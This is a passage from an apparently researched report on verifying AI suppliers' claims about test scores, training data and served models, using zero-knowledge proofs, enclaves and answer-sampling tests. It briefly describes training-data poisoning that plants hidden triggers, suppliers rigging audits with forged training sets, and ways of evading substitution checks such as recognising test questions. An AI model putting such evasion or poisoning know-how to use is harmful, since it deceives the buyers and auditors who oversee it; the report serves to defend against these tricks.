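The right-hand side can only be a whole number from 0 to 7. In case 4, the honest answer, y = 0, makes the left-hand side 1, so the bits 1, 0 and 0 work. If the supplier claimed y = 1 to improve its score, the left-hand side would be −2 and no bits would work.

More equations force each bit to be 0 or 1, count the answers that match the true ones, and compute the hash of the two weights. The supplier then proves that it knows secret numbers that satisfy every equation and give a count of 3 and a hash equal to H(W).

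### How a short file can check a long calculation

Representing a large model's computation takes billions of equations. Checking them one by one would take longer than running the model and would reveal the weights. Proof systems use polynomials to avoid both problems.

The supplier's software encodes all the numbers in the calculation as polynomials and publishes a hash that commits the supplier to them. Two particular polynomials are identical if every equation in the calculation holds, and differ if any equation fails. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so the checking program compares them at a random point. If d is a billion and there are 2¹²⁴ points to choose from, the chance that a false calculation passes is below one in 10²⁸.

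The supplier must not know the point before it commits to its numbers. The software therefore computes the point from the published hash, which also spares the supplier and the checker from exchanging messages. To hide the weights, the software mixes random numbers into the polynomials, so that the few values it reveals look equally random whatever the weights are. A short proof with these properties is called a zkSNARK.

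### From single answers to a proved score

South and colleagues used these proofs, generated with the EZKL toolkit, to verify test results for many kinds of model. They first converted each model to a standard format and built its circuit. This setup produces a large proving key, which the supplier keeps, and a verification key of a few kilobytes for everyone else.

The supplier then runs the model on the test questions as usual. For each question it saves a "witness" file containing the question, the answer and H(W), with the numbers rounded to suit the circuit. The software turns each witness into a proof. This is the slow step, but the supplier can do it after the test and spread it over many machines. Finally, the supplier packages the proofs as an evaluation attestation in one of three ways.

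The simplest option is to publish all the proofs and answers together. The bank can then compute the score itself and check things the supplier did not report, such as whether the model makes more mistakes with customers from poor districts. But a rival could train a copycat model on the answers. The answers can also reveal something about the weights. In the two-weight example, anyone can work out from them that w₁ is positive and w₂ is negative.

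Alternatively, the supplier can use an additional circuit that checks all the proofs and merges them into one. This still reveals every answer and takes more computation. South and colleagues think it is useful mainly on blockchains.

The most private option is a custom circuit that also grades the answers and reveals only the score, such as three out of four. The bank then can't compare districts unless the supplier also proves a score for each one. Somebody also has to audit the grading code, and a new type of test may need a new circuit.

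Grading in a circuit works best when the correct answer is a single word or number. To prove a score on a programming test, the supplier would also have to prove that the code the model wrote ran and gave the right output. If people grade the answers, no circuit can prove that they graded well, so others would need to see the answers to check the grades.

### What the first proofs cost

South and colleagues measured the cost of proving one output from several small models.

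| Model | Weights | Time to prove | Proving key | Proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | 0.1 s | 715 KB | 13 KB | 0.01 s |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 390 MB | 15 KB | 0.03 s |
| Image generator (second half only) | 1.1 million | 142 s | 16 GB | 1.9 MB | 0.42 s |
| nanoGPT, a tiny language model | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 219 GB | 0.7 MB | 2.69 s |

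Checking a proof already took little work. The time to produce one depends on how many equations the calculation needs, which is why nanoGPT took 20 times as long as the image generator despite having fewer weights. Proving a single nanoGPT token took 46 minutes, so a test with 1,000 one-token answers would have taken one machine 32 days. Memory was an even tighter limit, because the computer has to hold the proving key in memory.

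Systems designed for language models soon did much better. One, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove a pass through Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The proof was only 183 KB and took 2.4 seconds to check. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues reduced the proving time for the much smaller GPT-2 to about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor.

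*DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion weights. That estimate assumes a separate proof for each token. A language model writes one token at a time but can process a finished text in a single pass, so a supplier can generate the reply normally and prove all of it afterwards, which takes far less computation.

### What a supplier can prove now

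On November 2, *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) announced FlashProve, a system Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights are published. Maverick has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for any one token, and the amount of work FlashProve does depends mostly on the smaller number. FlashProve also loads the weights into the GPU a few layers at a time, which avoids the old memory limit.

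Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that one earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of Maverick's output. FlashProve needs about nine seconds, though the two figures may come from different hardware.

Later that month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) described a system that proves longer texts from a smaller model. Sable does not hide the weights, because each proof reveals a little about the calculation, and about 20,000 proofs would be enough to reveal the weights. It is therefore meant for models whose weights are already public, when a customer wants proof that a hosting company ran the right model.

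| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights |
| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second for a 4,096-token text |
| Work compared with running the model | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Main memory | About 290 GB | Up to 188 GB |
| Proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
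| Time to check | 17 s | 19 s |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

At an assumed GPU rent of $3 an hour, FlashProve costs about $7.50 per million tokens. Solberg's figure of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens works out to about $16 per million. FlashProve reaches its full speed only when it proves 24 requests together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives its speed for a single request as 17 tokens a second. The slower speed hardly matters for a test, since the supplier has all the questions at once and can prove them together.

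If each of the insurers' 1,000 invoices, with its instructions, filled FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens, one GPU could prove the whole test in about two and a half hours for less than $10. The proofs would take up 19 GB, and an ordinary computer would need nearly five hours to check them. Before the test, the supplier would spend about 39 minutes committing to the weights (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). That commitment covers about 16 million requests.

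Cost is therefore no longer a good reason to refuse a proved test of this kind. The 1,024-token limit is a bigger obstacle, because an insurance claim with letters attached can easily exceed it. By default, FlashProve also proves only one token, the model's most likely next token. That is enough if the answer is a single token that means "pay" or "investigate". For a longer reply, FlashProve offers a looser check of every token, but that check doesn't detect whether the supplier cut the reply short. Sable checks the whole reply, including where it stops.

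The start-up Attestable may offer longer proofs. It launched on August 11 with $20 million from investors, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Attestable says its limit is 16,000 tokens, but it calls its speed measurements early results.

### The model in the proof and the model in service

GPUs normally run models with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest, so the order of addition can change the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Proof systems need a calculation with one right result, so FlashProve and Sable replace the original model with a version that uses whole numbers.

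The two versions sometimes give different answers. In Solberg's comparison on a set of Wikipedia articles, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A different token is not necessarily worse, and on two newer models the whole-number version lost at most 1.6 percentage points on a general-knowledge exam and 1.7 on school mathematics. Solberg notes that FlashProve's version differs from the original at 6.8% or 9.4% of positions, depending on the text, and that its developers ran no such exams, so outsiders cannot tell how well FlashProve's proved version of Maverick would do on a real task.

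If the supplier proves a score for the whole-number version and then serves the original, the bank uses a slightly different model from the one that was scored. The supplier could avoid this by serving the whole-number version, and Solberg wrote software to do that. It produces text about as fast as a standard compressed version when handling one request, and at 79% of that version's speed when handling 32.

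*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead leaves the original model in service, accepts small rounding errors, and proves only a random sample of the steps in the calculation. Unlike H(W), its commitment also covers the supplier's hidden instructions to the model. But at the default settings, a supplier could break the rules for just under half of the tokens in every reply without detection.

That tolerance is a serious weakness in a test. If a model reasons for 200 tokens before it gives a one-token verdict, the supplier could change the verdict by breaking the rules for only one token in about 200. Song's design is meant to catch a supplier that saves money by running a cheaper model, and it explicitly does not cover this kind of tampering. The design is also less mature. Its fastest version took 450 seconds to prove a reply from a model with 600 million weights, and Song has yet to complete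 the mathematical argument that this version hides the weights.

### What a valid proof leaves open

South and colleagues acknowledge that an attestation "is only as useful as the evaluation itself". A supplier that chooses the test can make an ordinary model look good. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time, and the supplier runs it on twenty random sets of 100 invoices. The best of the twenty scores will be about 91% on average. The supplier could publish a valid proof of that score without mentioning the other nineteen.

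A valid proof also does not show whether the supplier trained the model on the test invoices. The insurers can prevent both problems by choosing and sending the invoices only after the supplier has published H(W). Unlike an ordinary test, the proof then rules out the possibility that the supplier's staff or a stronger model answered the questions. But the supplier now has the invoices, so the insurers need new ones for its next model. Collecting and labelling 1,000 good forgeries would probably cost them far more than the proofs.

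The circuit can also reveal how the supplier built the model. Anyone who checks an EZKL proof can tell the model's general type, and the proof's size can hint at the model's size. *NanoZK* (2026) avoids the second leak by proving each part of a layer separately, with a proof of about 3.5 KB whatever the layer's width. Song also tries to hide the number and width of the layers, but has not yet found a complete way to hide the type of model. These leaks matter little to the bank, but a supplier that considers its design a trade secret may refuse to take part.

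Mistakes in the software are a risk for the bank. In Sable's arithmetic, for example, numbers start again at zero after about two billion. A larger total would come back as a small number, and a dishonest supplier could use that to prove a false answer. Solberg therefore added limits that keep every total in range, and tested the checker with forged proofs.

FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof, to prove that their protocol is sound and hides the weights. They also used it to prove that a slow reference checker accepts only valid statements. The faster checker, which most people would use, agreed with the slow one on every test proof. But Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean proofs and the working program match exactly. A bank relying on the result for large payments could run the slow checker on a few of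 the proofs.

### Keeping the questions secret too

Two other cryptographic methods can hide the questions from the supplier. With homomorphic encryption, the insurers encrypt their invoices and keep the key. The supplier runs its model on the encrypted numbers and gets encrypted answers that only the insurers can read. This works because the encryption preserves arithmetic. In a simple version, combining the encrypted forms of 3 and 4 gives an encrypted 7.

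In secure multi-party computation, both sides split their secrets into random-looking shares. The supplier might split a weight of 7 into 52 and −45, keep one share and send the other to the insurers, who learn nothing from it alone. The insurers split their invoices likewise. Each side can add the shares it holds on its own, but multiplication generally requires the two to exchange messages, and a language model needs billions of multiplications. According to *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), both methods add a great deal of work, and communication accounts for much of it in multi-party computation.

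Neither homomorphic encryption nor multi-party computation automatically shows that the supplier used the right weights. Under homomorphic encryption, the supplier could run a different model on the encrypted invoices, and the insurers would decrypt the answers without noticing. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, rate homomorphic encryption as providing no verification and multi-party computation as providing limited verification. They rate the overhead of homomorphic encryption as very high, above that of zero-knowledge proofs.

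In principle, the supplier could run the model on encrypted invoices and prove that it used the weights behind H(W). But the proof would have to cover the encrypted calculation, which is much larger than the original one. If both the model and the test questions must stay secret, an enclave is far more practical, provided that both sides trust the chip.

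## What can a supplier prove about its training data?

A bank may worry that the supplier trained the model on the bank's own claims files, or on copyrighted works or personal records used without permission. It may also worry that somebody poisoned the data, for example by planting invoices that teach the model to accept invoices with a certain letterhead. Another worry is that the training files included the insurers' test invoices.

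In each case the bank hopes to learn that something was not in the data, which is much harder to prove than its presence.

### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

The bank can sometimes prove by itself that a supplier trained on its files. Before uploading them, it could add a fictitious claimant with a random twelve-digit policy number. If a later model outputs that number when a stranger types in the claimant's name, the supplier almost certainly trained on the files, since a guess would be right one time in a trillion. If the model doesn't output the number, the bank learns little, because models cannot reproduce most of what they trained on.

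A supplier could offer a subtler version of this test using the method in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The supplier commits to its weights and then proves how well the model predicts a text that an auditor chooses. An unusually good prediction suggests that the model memorised the text. Liang and colleagues added up separately measured operations to estimate that a proof for a 512-token text would take 131 seconds on a model with 13 billion weights. The method never examines the training data, despite the phrase "proof of training" in the paper's title, and a poor prediction does not show that the text was absent.

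To show that it didn't train a model on particular data, a supplier needs a complete list of the model's training data, a search of that list, and evidence that it trained the model on nothing else.

### Committing to a dataset

A supplier can commit to a list of files without publishing it by building a hash tree. It hashes every file, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then keeps pairing and hashing the results until a single hash remains. Publishing that last hash, the root, fixes every file in the tree. To show that a file is one of a billion in the tree, the supplier reveals about 30 more hashes, one for each level (2³⁰ is just over a billion). The buyer uses them with the file's own hash to recompute the root and checks that it matches the published one.

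If the supplier sorts the files by their hashes, it can also show that a file is not in the tree by revealing the two neighbouring entries between which the file's hash would fall. This rules out only an exact copy, so the tree could still contain the same invoice with one extra space. The supplier may also have trained on files that it left out of the tree, so the bank needs evidence that connects the root to the weights.

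### Re-running part of the training

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a trusted auditor repeat some of the training to check whether the supplier's data produced the model. The supplier gives the auditor its data, code and the copies of the weights it saved during training.

A dishonest supplier might invent a false dataset and arrange it so that training on it appears to lead to the real weights. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues make the supplier derive a starting number, or seed, from the data itself:

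s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₙ) ‖ r),

where d₁ to dₙ are the training texts and r is a short random number that the supplier picks. The seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the texts. Changing one character of one text reshuffles everything, so the supplier cannot adjust a false dataset until it fits.

Because a model briefly overfits to the texts it was just trained on, the auditor can then test whether the supplier used the texts it declared. For each saved copy of the weights, the auditor compares how well the model predicts a sample of the texts declared for the latest segment of training with how well it predicts texts it was never trained on. If the supplier skipped some of the declared texts, the model predicts those no better than the texts outside its training data. Where the results look suspicious, the auditor repeats that segment of the training and compares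 the resulting weights with the saved ones.

In experiments on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, the comparison detected when the supplier had skipped as little as 5% of a segment. Sampling 1% of the texts took 1.3% as much computing as the original training. Repeating one of the 18 segments would add 5.6%.

Undeclared additions are harder to catch because the auditor does not know which texts to test. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to one segment, the weights changed by a suspicious amount, and repeating the segment exposed the addition. But 1,000 test invoices of 1,000 tokens each would make up only 0.2% of a segment, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions and so cannot detect copyright violations or hidden backdoors. *Training Witnesses* (2026) also reports that such statistical tests seldom detect added data.

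The method can therefore expose a supplier that lies about a large part of its data, but it mostly does not address the bank's four worries. The auditor also has to see the data and weights, and needs hardware that can reproduce the training. The method does not cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own training material as it trains. Leading suppliers now use reinforcement learning heavily.

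### Proving every step

A zero-knowledge proof of training can rule out even small undeclared additions to the training data without revealing the data or the weights. Training consists of many small updates. For each one, the supplier proves that it ran the model on certain committed examples, measured the error, and adjusted the weights by the prescribed rule. Each update must start from the weights that the previous one produced. If the proofs cover the whole run from a random start, the supplier cannot have trained on an undeclared file.

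Proving how a model was trained is much harder than proving how it produced a single answer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that training runs for a long time, depends on its own earlier results and often involves randomness. The systems built so far cover small models or small changes to larger ones.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and others (2023) | Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | 600 s, plus 3,690 s for the commitment | 30 s |
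| Kaizen (2024) | Image classifier, 10 million weights | 882 s per update | 0.13 s |
| ZkAudit (2024) | Small image classifier | Up to 328 s per update on one image | 0.01 s |
| zkLoRA (2025) | Language models with 3 to 13 billion weights, fine-tuning only | 122 to 249 s per update on one text | 1.9 to 3.7 s |

The figures come from different computers, so they are only roughly comparable. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works on much larger models because it proves training done with a common shortcut called low-rank adaptation, in which the supplier freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of additional ones. It was tested on versions of Meta's Llama and OPT models.

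A small company might fine-tune such a model on 10,000 licensed insurance files, one at a time. Proving this would take one GPU two to four weeks and cost $1,000 to $2,000 at $3 an hour. These estimates exclude the commitments, which took Liao and colleagues another 156 to 554 seconds. For most of the models, the commitments took longer to produce than the proofs. A supplier could afford this for a valuable contract.

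*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) puts the time to prove one of these fine-tuning updates at about 1,000 times the time to perform it. If the same ratio applied to the cost of GPT-4's full training, reportedly $78 million, the proof would cost $78 billion.

A fine-tuning proof can show the bank that the small company fine-tuned Meta's model on only those 10,000 files, but it doesn't cover the trillions of words that Meta had already used to train the model.

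### Asking questions about hidden data

A proof of training shows a buyer only that the supplier used the files behind a certain root. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, which lets outsiders ask what those files contain.

The supplier first publishes a commitment to each training item, trains in an order set by a public source of random numbers, and proves every update. It also publishes a commitment to the final weights. Anyone can then propose a question, written as a program that takes the data and weights as inputs. The supplier runs the program in private, then publishes the answer with a proof that it used the same data and weights as in training.

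For a copyright audit, the program converts each training image into a list of numbers that describes its features, and checks that none is too similar to the copyright holder's picture. This can catch a cropped or recoloured copy that comparing hashes would miss. On a set of 1,020 flower photographs, the audit cost $108, or about 10 cents an image. At that rate, auditing a billion images would cost around $100 million. The result also depends on how similar someone decides two pictures must be to count as a copy.

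Another audit tests how the model would have behaved if the supplier had trained it differently. The supplier trains the model twice and proves both runs, which cost $8,456 for a small system that recommends films. In principle, the bank could use this audit to learn whether a batch of suspicious invoices had changed the model's behaviour. The bank would have to know which invoices to suspect, because ZkAudit does not detect poisoned data. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture.

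### Statements signed by an enclave

An enclave can do the same job with far less computation, provided the buyer trusts the chip. It reads the data, trains the model or calculates a statistic, and signs a statement linking the result to hashes of the inputs.

Researchers first applied the idea to the make-up of a dataset. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (2023) examined ways to show, for instance, what proportion of the records describe women. One was to infer it from the model's weights, and another was to have two companies compute it from secret shares of the data. *Laminator* (2024) moved the calculation into an enclave, which signs the statistic along with a hash of the dataset. This could help the bank check a supplier's claim that poor districts are properly represented in its training data.

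Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, extended the method to language models, whose training data is often too large for the enclave's memory. The data stays on an ordinary disk, where the computer's owner could alter it between one reading and the next. The enclave therefore hashes each record as it reads it. Training reads the records in random order, so the enclave multiplies the hashes together:

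h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n).

The product of the records' hashes is the same whatever order the enclave reads them in. The enclave therefore gets the expected product if it reads every record once, and a different one if the owner replaced or repeated a record. Each hash also includes the record's number, which exposes any attempt to swap two records.

On an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100, these measurements added 5.6% to the time to train a GPT-2 model and 1.4% to the time to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B. Both figures leave out the slowdown from the enclave itself, but they are still far below zkLoRA's factor of 1,000. Chantasantitam and colleagues also let users add their own measurements, so the insurers could ask for one that searches the training files for their test invoices.

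The statements can form a chain. One might show that the enclave cleaned a dataset in a certain way, the next that it fine-tuned a model on the result, and a third that this model produced a particular answer. But the work covers one GPU at a time and does not show how to do the same for training across thousands. It also assumes that nobody physically tampers with the hardware, which the supplier may own.

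### When the data is not what the supplier says

These methods all tie a model to the files that the supplier committed to, but none shows that those files are what the supplier says they are. A supplier could have another model paraphrase the bank's claims files, commit to the paraphrases and label them "synthetic". The proof of training would still be valid, and a search for the originals would probably find nothing. Poisoned data poses the same problem. A commitment shows that nobody changed a web page after the supplier recorded it, but an attacker may have changed it before then.

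A supplier can also use this freedom to cheat on audits. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how a supplier that knows the audit data can build a training set around it. The supplier then trains honestly on the forged set, so every proof is correct. In one experiment, the resulting model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on new data of the same kind. Luck and colleagues built similar attacks on fairness and privacy audits, and simple statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not detect the attacks.

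The paper also reviewed nine published schemes for certifying models. Three were open to this attack, three more would be if the auditor used public test data, and three resisted it. The flaw was in how the auditor interpreted the proof, since the cryptography was sound in all nine schemes.

Luck and colleagues recommend the same precaution as for proved test scores: each audit should use fresh data, which the supplier sees only after committing to its model. This protects claims about how a model behaves, but not claims about where the training data came from, since no test can reveal whether a photograph was licensed.

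In those cases, someone other than the supplier has to vouch for the data. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) notes that work on proofs of training generally assumes the data is genuine and relies on outside checks or trusted sources to establish that. In *ZKPROV* (2025), a trusted authority signs each approved dataset, and the supplier proves that its model was trained on a signed dataset without revealing the contents. An association of insurers could be that authority for claims files, but it would have to examine the files properly. No such authority exists for the billions of web pages used to train a general-purpose model.

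In a weaker arrangement, the supplier labels its own data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) uses a hash tree to record each source, its licence and a limit on how much of it the supplier may use. The proof then shows that training respected the limits. The paper reports 17 to 31 seconds per update, but this is hard to interpret because, according to Xia and colleagues' comparison, the paper does not give the model's size. The buyer must also trust the supplier's licence entries, although a false entry in a fixed record would be useful evidence in court.

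### Disclosure, promises and indemnities

No leading supplier appears to offer customers any of these proofs. Buyers rely on what suppliers disclose and promise.

The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on a standard form. They must name the large public datasets they used, and state whether they licensed data or trained on data from their own users. They must also list the websites from which they took the most content, normally the top 10% of domains. Suppliers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

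The bank can use the form to check whether a supplier trains on user data at all, and a large newspaper can look for its website. The owner of a small website may not find theirs, because the supplier doesn't have to list the other 90% of domains. The form doesn't list individual works, and the EU's AI Office does not check the data work by work. A company that only lightly fine-tunes someone else's model generally doesn't have to publish a summary of the data it added.

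A supplier can also provide a data-origin statement, usually in confidence, that lists the source, owner and licence of each dataset. If the statement names a company that licensed 50,000 repair invoices, the bank can call that company to check. The call provides evidence of origin that none of the cryptographic methods can supply alone, but only for the datasets listed.

The bank depends mainly on the contract to keep its own files out of training. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise not to train on business customers' content by default. The bank cannot see whether they keep this promise, but it can check their SOC 2 reports for tests of the controls that keep customers' files out of training systems. It can also use the fictitious policy number as an easy additional check.

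An indemnity is a promise to pay if a third party sues the customer. Since 2023, Google has covered claims about both its training data and its models' output. Other large suppliers offer similar protection, typically if the customer leaves the safety filters on and does not try to copy protected works.

An indemnity can give the bank only indirect evidence about the training data. If a careful supplier expects copyright claims to cost it $1,000 per customer and a careless one expects $10,000, the promise is cheaper for the careful supplier, as Spence's theory requires of a good signal. In practice the signal is weaker, because the large suppliers all make some such offer, so it hardly distinguishes between them. A start-up with little money can also promise anything, since it could never pay. Indemnities mostly cover intellectual property, so if the test invoices were in the training data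 and the model therefore misses more forgeries than the bank expected from its score, the bank bears that loss unless its contract provides otherwise.

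## How can a buyer tell that the model it is served is the one that was tested?

A test result applies only to the model that was tested. If an evaluator tested one model in March and the bank is using a different one in June, the bank has no test result for the new model, however reliable the enclave or proof used to verify the March score.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains why a supplier might serve a different model from the one that was tested. It can serve a smaller model, or compress the weights to save memory, and still charge the same price. It may also send requests to another version when its computers are busy, without meaning to cheat anyone. An honest update also replaces the tested model, and the new version may do better at most tasks but miss more forgeries.

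### Served models that differed from their description

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 with the weights Meta had published. Eleven gave measurably different answers, and a few were further from the real Llama than some unrelated models are. Only two of the nine companies running the services had disclosed changes that could affect the answers. Liang co-founded one of the nine, Together AI, whose services all passed, though the researchers did not share the work with any of the companies before publication.

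Resellers have a worse record. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined three unofficial services that resell access to leading models, often in countries where the developers do not sell access themselves. It used a fingerprinting test, which predicts a model's identity from its answers to set questions. On 11 of 24 connections, the prediction did not match the advertised model. Two of the services returned answers to GPT-5 requests that resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small free model.

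Some of those mismatches may be errors. Four of the 11 pointed to a more expensive model than the advertised one, which a cheating reseller would have little reason to serve. The fingerprint also missed a serious problem. It correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, but their answers to medical exam questions were about 37% correct, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The services may have run the right model with the wrong settings.

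Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten gateways that sell access to many models. Their software recognised 97% of the answers from OpenAI's own service as GPT-5. Across the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the share ranged from 13% to 97%.

The most recent study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 resellers of two current models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, in October 2026. It flagged seven of the ten resellers that undercut the official price and two of the other ten. Repeat tests 11 to 18 days later added or removed a flag for 7 of the 35 combinations of reseller and model, so passing once is weak evidence that a reseller would pass next month. Five resellers also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical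 requests. These resellers may have added hidden instructions to each request or miscounted the tokens.

All of these companies run or resell somebody else's model. None of the studies shows a developer secretly swapping its own model, and an outsider would struggle to show it, because outsiders normally use the developer's own service as the standard of comparison. On this evidence, the bank has more reason to worry about the small software company that sends the bank's invoices to a large developer's model than about the developer.

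### Comparing samples of answers

The bank can send the same questions to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. One pair of answers proves little, because most services choose words partly at random, so Gao and colleagues compare many. For each question they count the positions at which two answers have the same token, and compute

D = A + B − 2C,

where A is the average count for two answers from the trusted copy, B for two answers from the service, and C for one of each. If A is 20, B is 24 and C is 18, then D is 8. If both sides run the same model, the three averages should be about equal and D close to zero. To see how large D can get by chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two sides many times and recalculates it.

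With ten answers to each of 25 questions, this test typically detected compressed or otherwise altered models 77% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it always detected swaps between unrelated models, and detected a small Llama model served in place of a large one 75% of the time.

Cai and colleagues found that when a dishonest supplier substituted a compressed model for only 20% of answers, the test did no better than chance. A supplier could also avoid detection by recognising well-known test questions and sending only those to the real model. Ordinary accuracy tests barely detect compression. On a general-knowledge exam, one version of Llama scored 78.2% and its compressed copy 77.8%. Mild compression may therefore do the bank little harm, although that study did not include questions about forged invoices.

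*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. According to *DiFR*, the auditor collects one answer per question from the service and typically 100 from the copy, then ranks the service's answer among the copy's answers by the probability the copy assigns to the words in each. If the service runs the same model as the copy, the ranks should be evenly distributed.

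A newer test does much better at finding partial swaps. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, measure how surprising each answer is to the advertised model, which they run themselves. A token's surprise is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. For each answer they calculate

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

Honest services use different settings, which shift all the scores together, so the researchers first adjust for that shift. They then count the answers with z above 3, because a substitute model tends to give a few answers that are strange under any setting. With 200 requests, the test caught a 10% swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials with different substitutes and settings. Neither of the older tests caught any of the 10% swaps in the comparison. On 26 services that appeared honest, the false alarm rate never exceeded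 7%.

This test requires the weights, so the bank can't use it on GPT or Claude. For such models, *KBF* (2026) uses factual questions at the edge of what a model knows, where each model has its own pattern of right and wrong answers. It caught all 155 complete swaps its developers tried and raised no false alarms in 28 further tests, though its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 10%. Wu and colleagues built their questions on the same idea and measured how well the questions work when only some answers come from a substitute model.

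| Test | Advertised model and substitute | Caught at 10% of answers | Caught at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Mei and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by the previous release from an outside host | 69% | 98% |
| Mei and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by the previous release from its developer's platform | 0% | 7% |
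| Wu and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, replaced by Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 100% |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra, replaced by Luna | 0% | 4% |

The rows for Mei and colleagues cover long replies. The differences between rows matter more to the bank than the averages, because a supplier can choose the substitute that is hardest to detect. The GPT-6 Astra resellers that Wu and colleagues did not flag could still have been using Luna for a quarter of their answers.

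A flag also doesn't prove that a supplier cheated. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) identifies models by prompting them for random numbers, because each model's answers are biased in their own way. The test flagged 14 of 15 pairs of companies serving the same model, because the companies compressed it differently or ran it with different software.

The bank's best reference is probably its own records. In March, when the evaluator tests the model, the bank can submit a few hundred ordinary invoices several times each and save the answers. It can then submit the same invoices in June and compare the results. The supplier would find it hard to tell these queries from the bank's normal ones. But the comparison detects only a change since March, so someone else has to confirm that the bank was using the tested model then.

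### Demanding proof of past answers

South and colleagues suggest that a supplier answer at once and prove the answer later, if the customer asks. The bank picks an invoice it submitted earlier and the answer it received. The supplier must provide a zero-knowledge proof that the weights with the published hash produce that answer for that invoice. Recognising test questions no longer helps the supplier, because it has already answered by the time it learns which answers the bank will check.

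Suppose a share f of the answers came from another model, and the bank checks k answers at random with a perfect check. Each check misses the swap with probability 1 − f, so the chance of catching it at least once is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

With f = 5% and k = 60, the chance of catching at least one swapped answer is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. To keep that chance when the supplier swaps a smaller share, the bank needs roughly 3/f checks, or 300 for a 1% swap and 3,000 for a 0.1% swap. At FlashProve's reported speed, 60 proofs of about 1,000 tokens each would take one GPU less than ten minutes and cost around 50 cents. A supplier that swaps only 1% of its answers saves very little money, so 60 checks a month would deter most cheating for profit. They would not reliably find an intruder's change that affects one invoice in 100,000.

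The proof shows that the tested model gives a certain answer, not that it produced the answer the bank received. If the answer is just "pay" or "investigate", a cheaper model will often give the same one. If the two models agree on 90% of invoices, only a tenth of the substituted answers can fail a challenge, and the chance of catching a 5% swap with 60 checks falls to 1 − 0.995⁶⁰, or 26%. The substituted answers that pass are at least ones the tested model would also have given. The bank could make such matches much rarer by asking for a few sentences of explanation with each verdict and challenging the whole reply.

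Honest suppliers will also fail some challenges, for example because the proof uses a whole-number version of the model that occasionally differs from the one in service. Zhang, Zhang and Qin give a formula for their own test that applies here too. If a check wrongly fails a genuine answer with probability α and correctly fails a substituted one with probability q, the share of failures is

(1 − f)α + fq.

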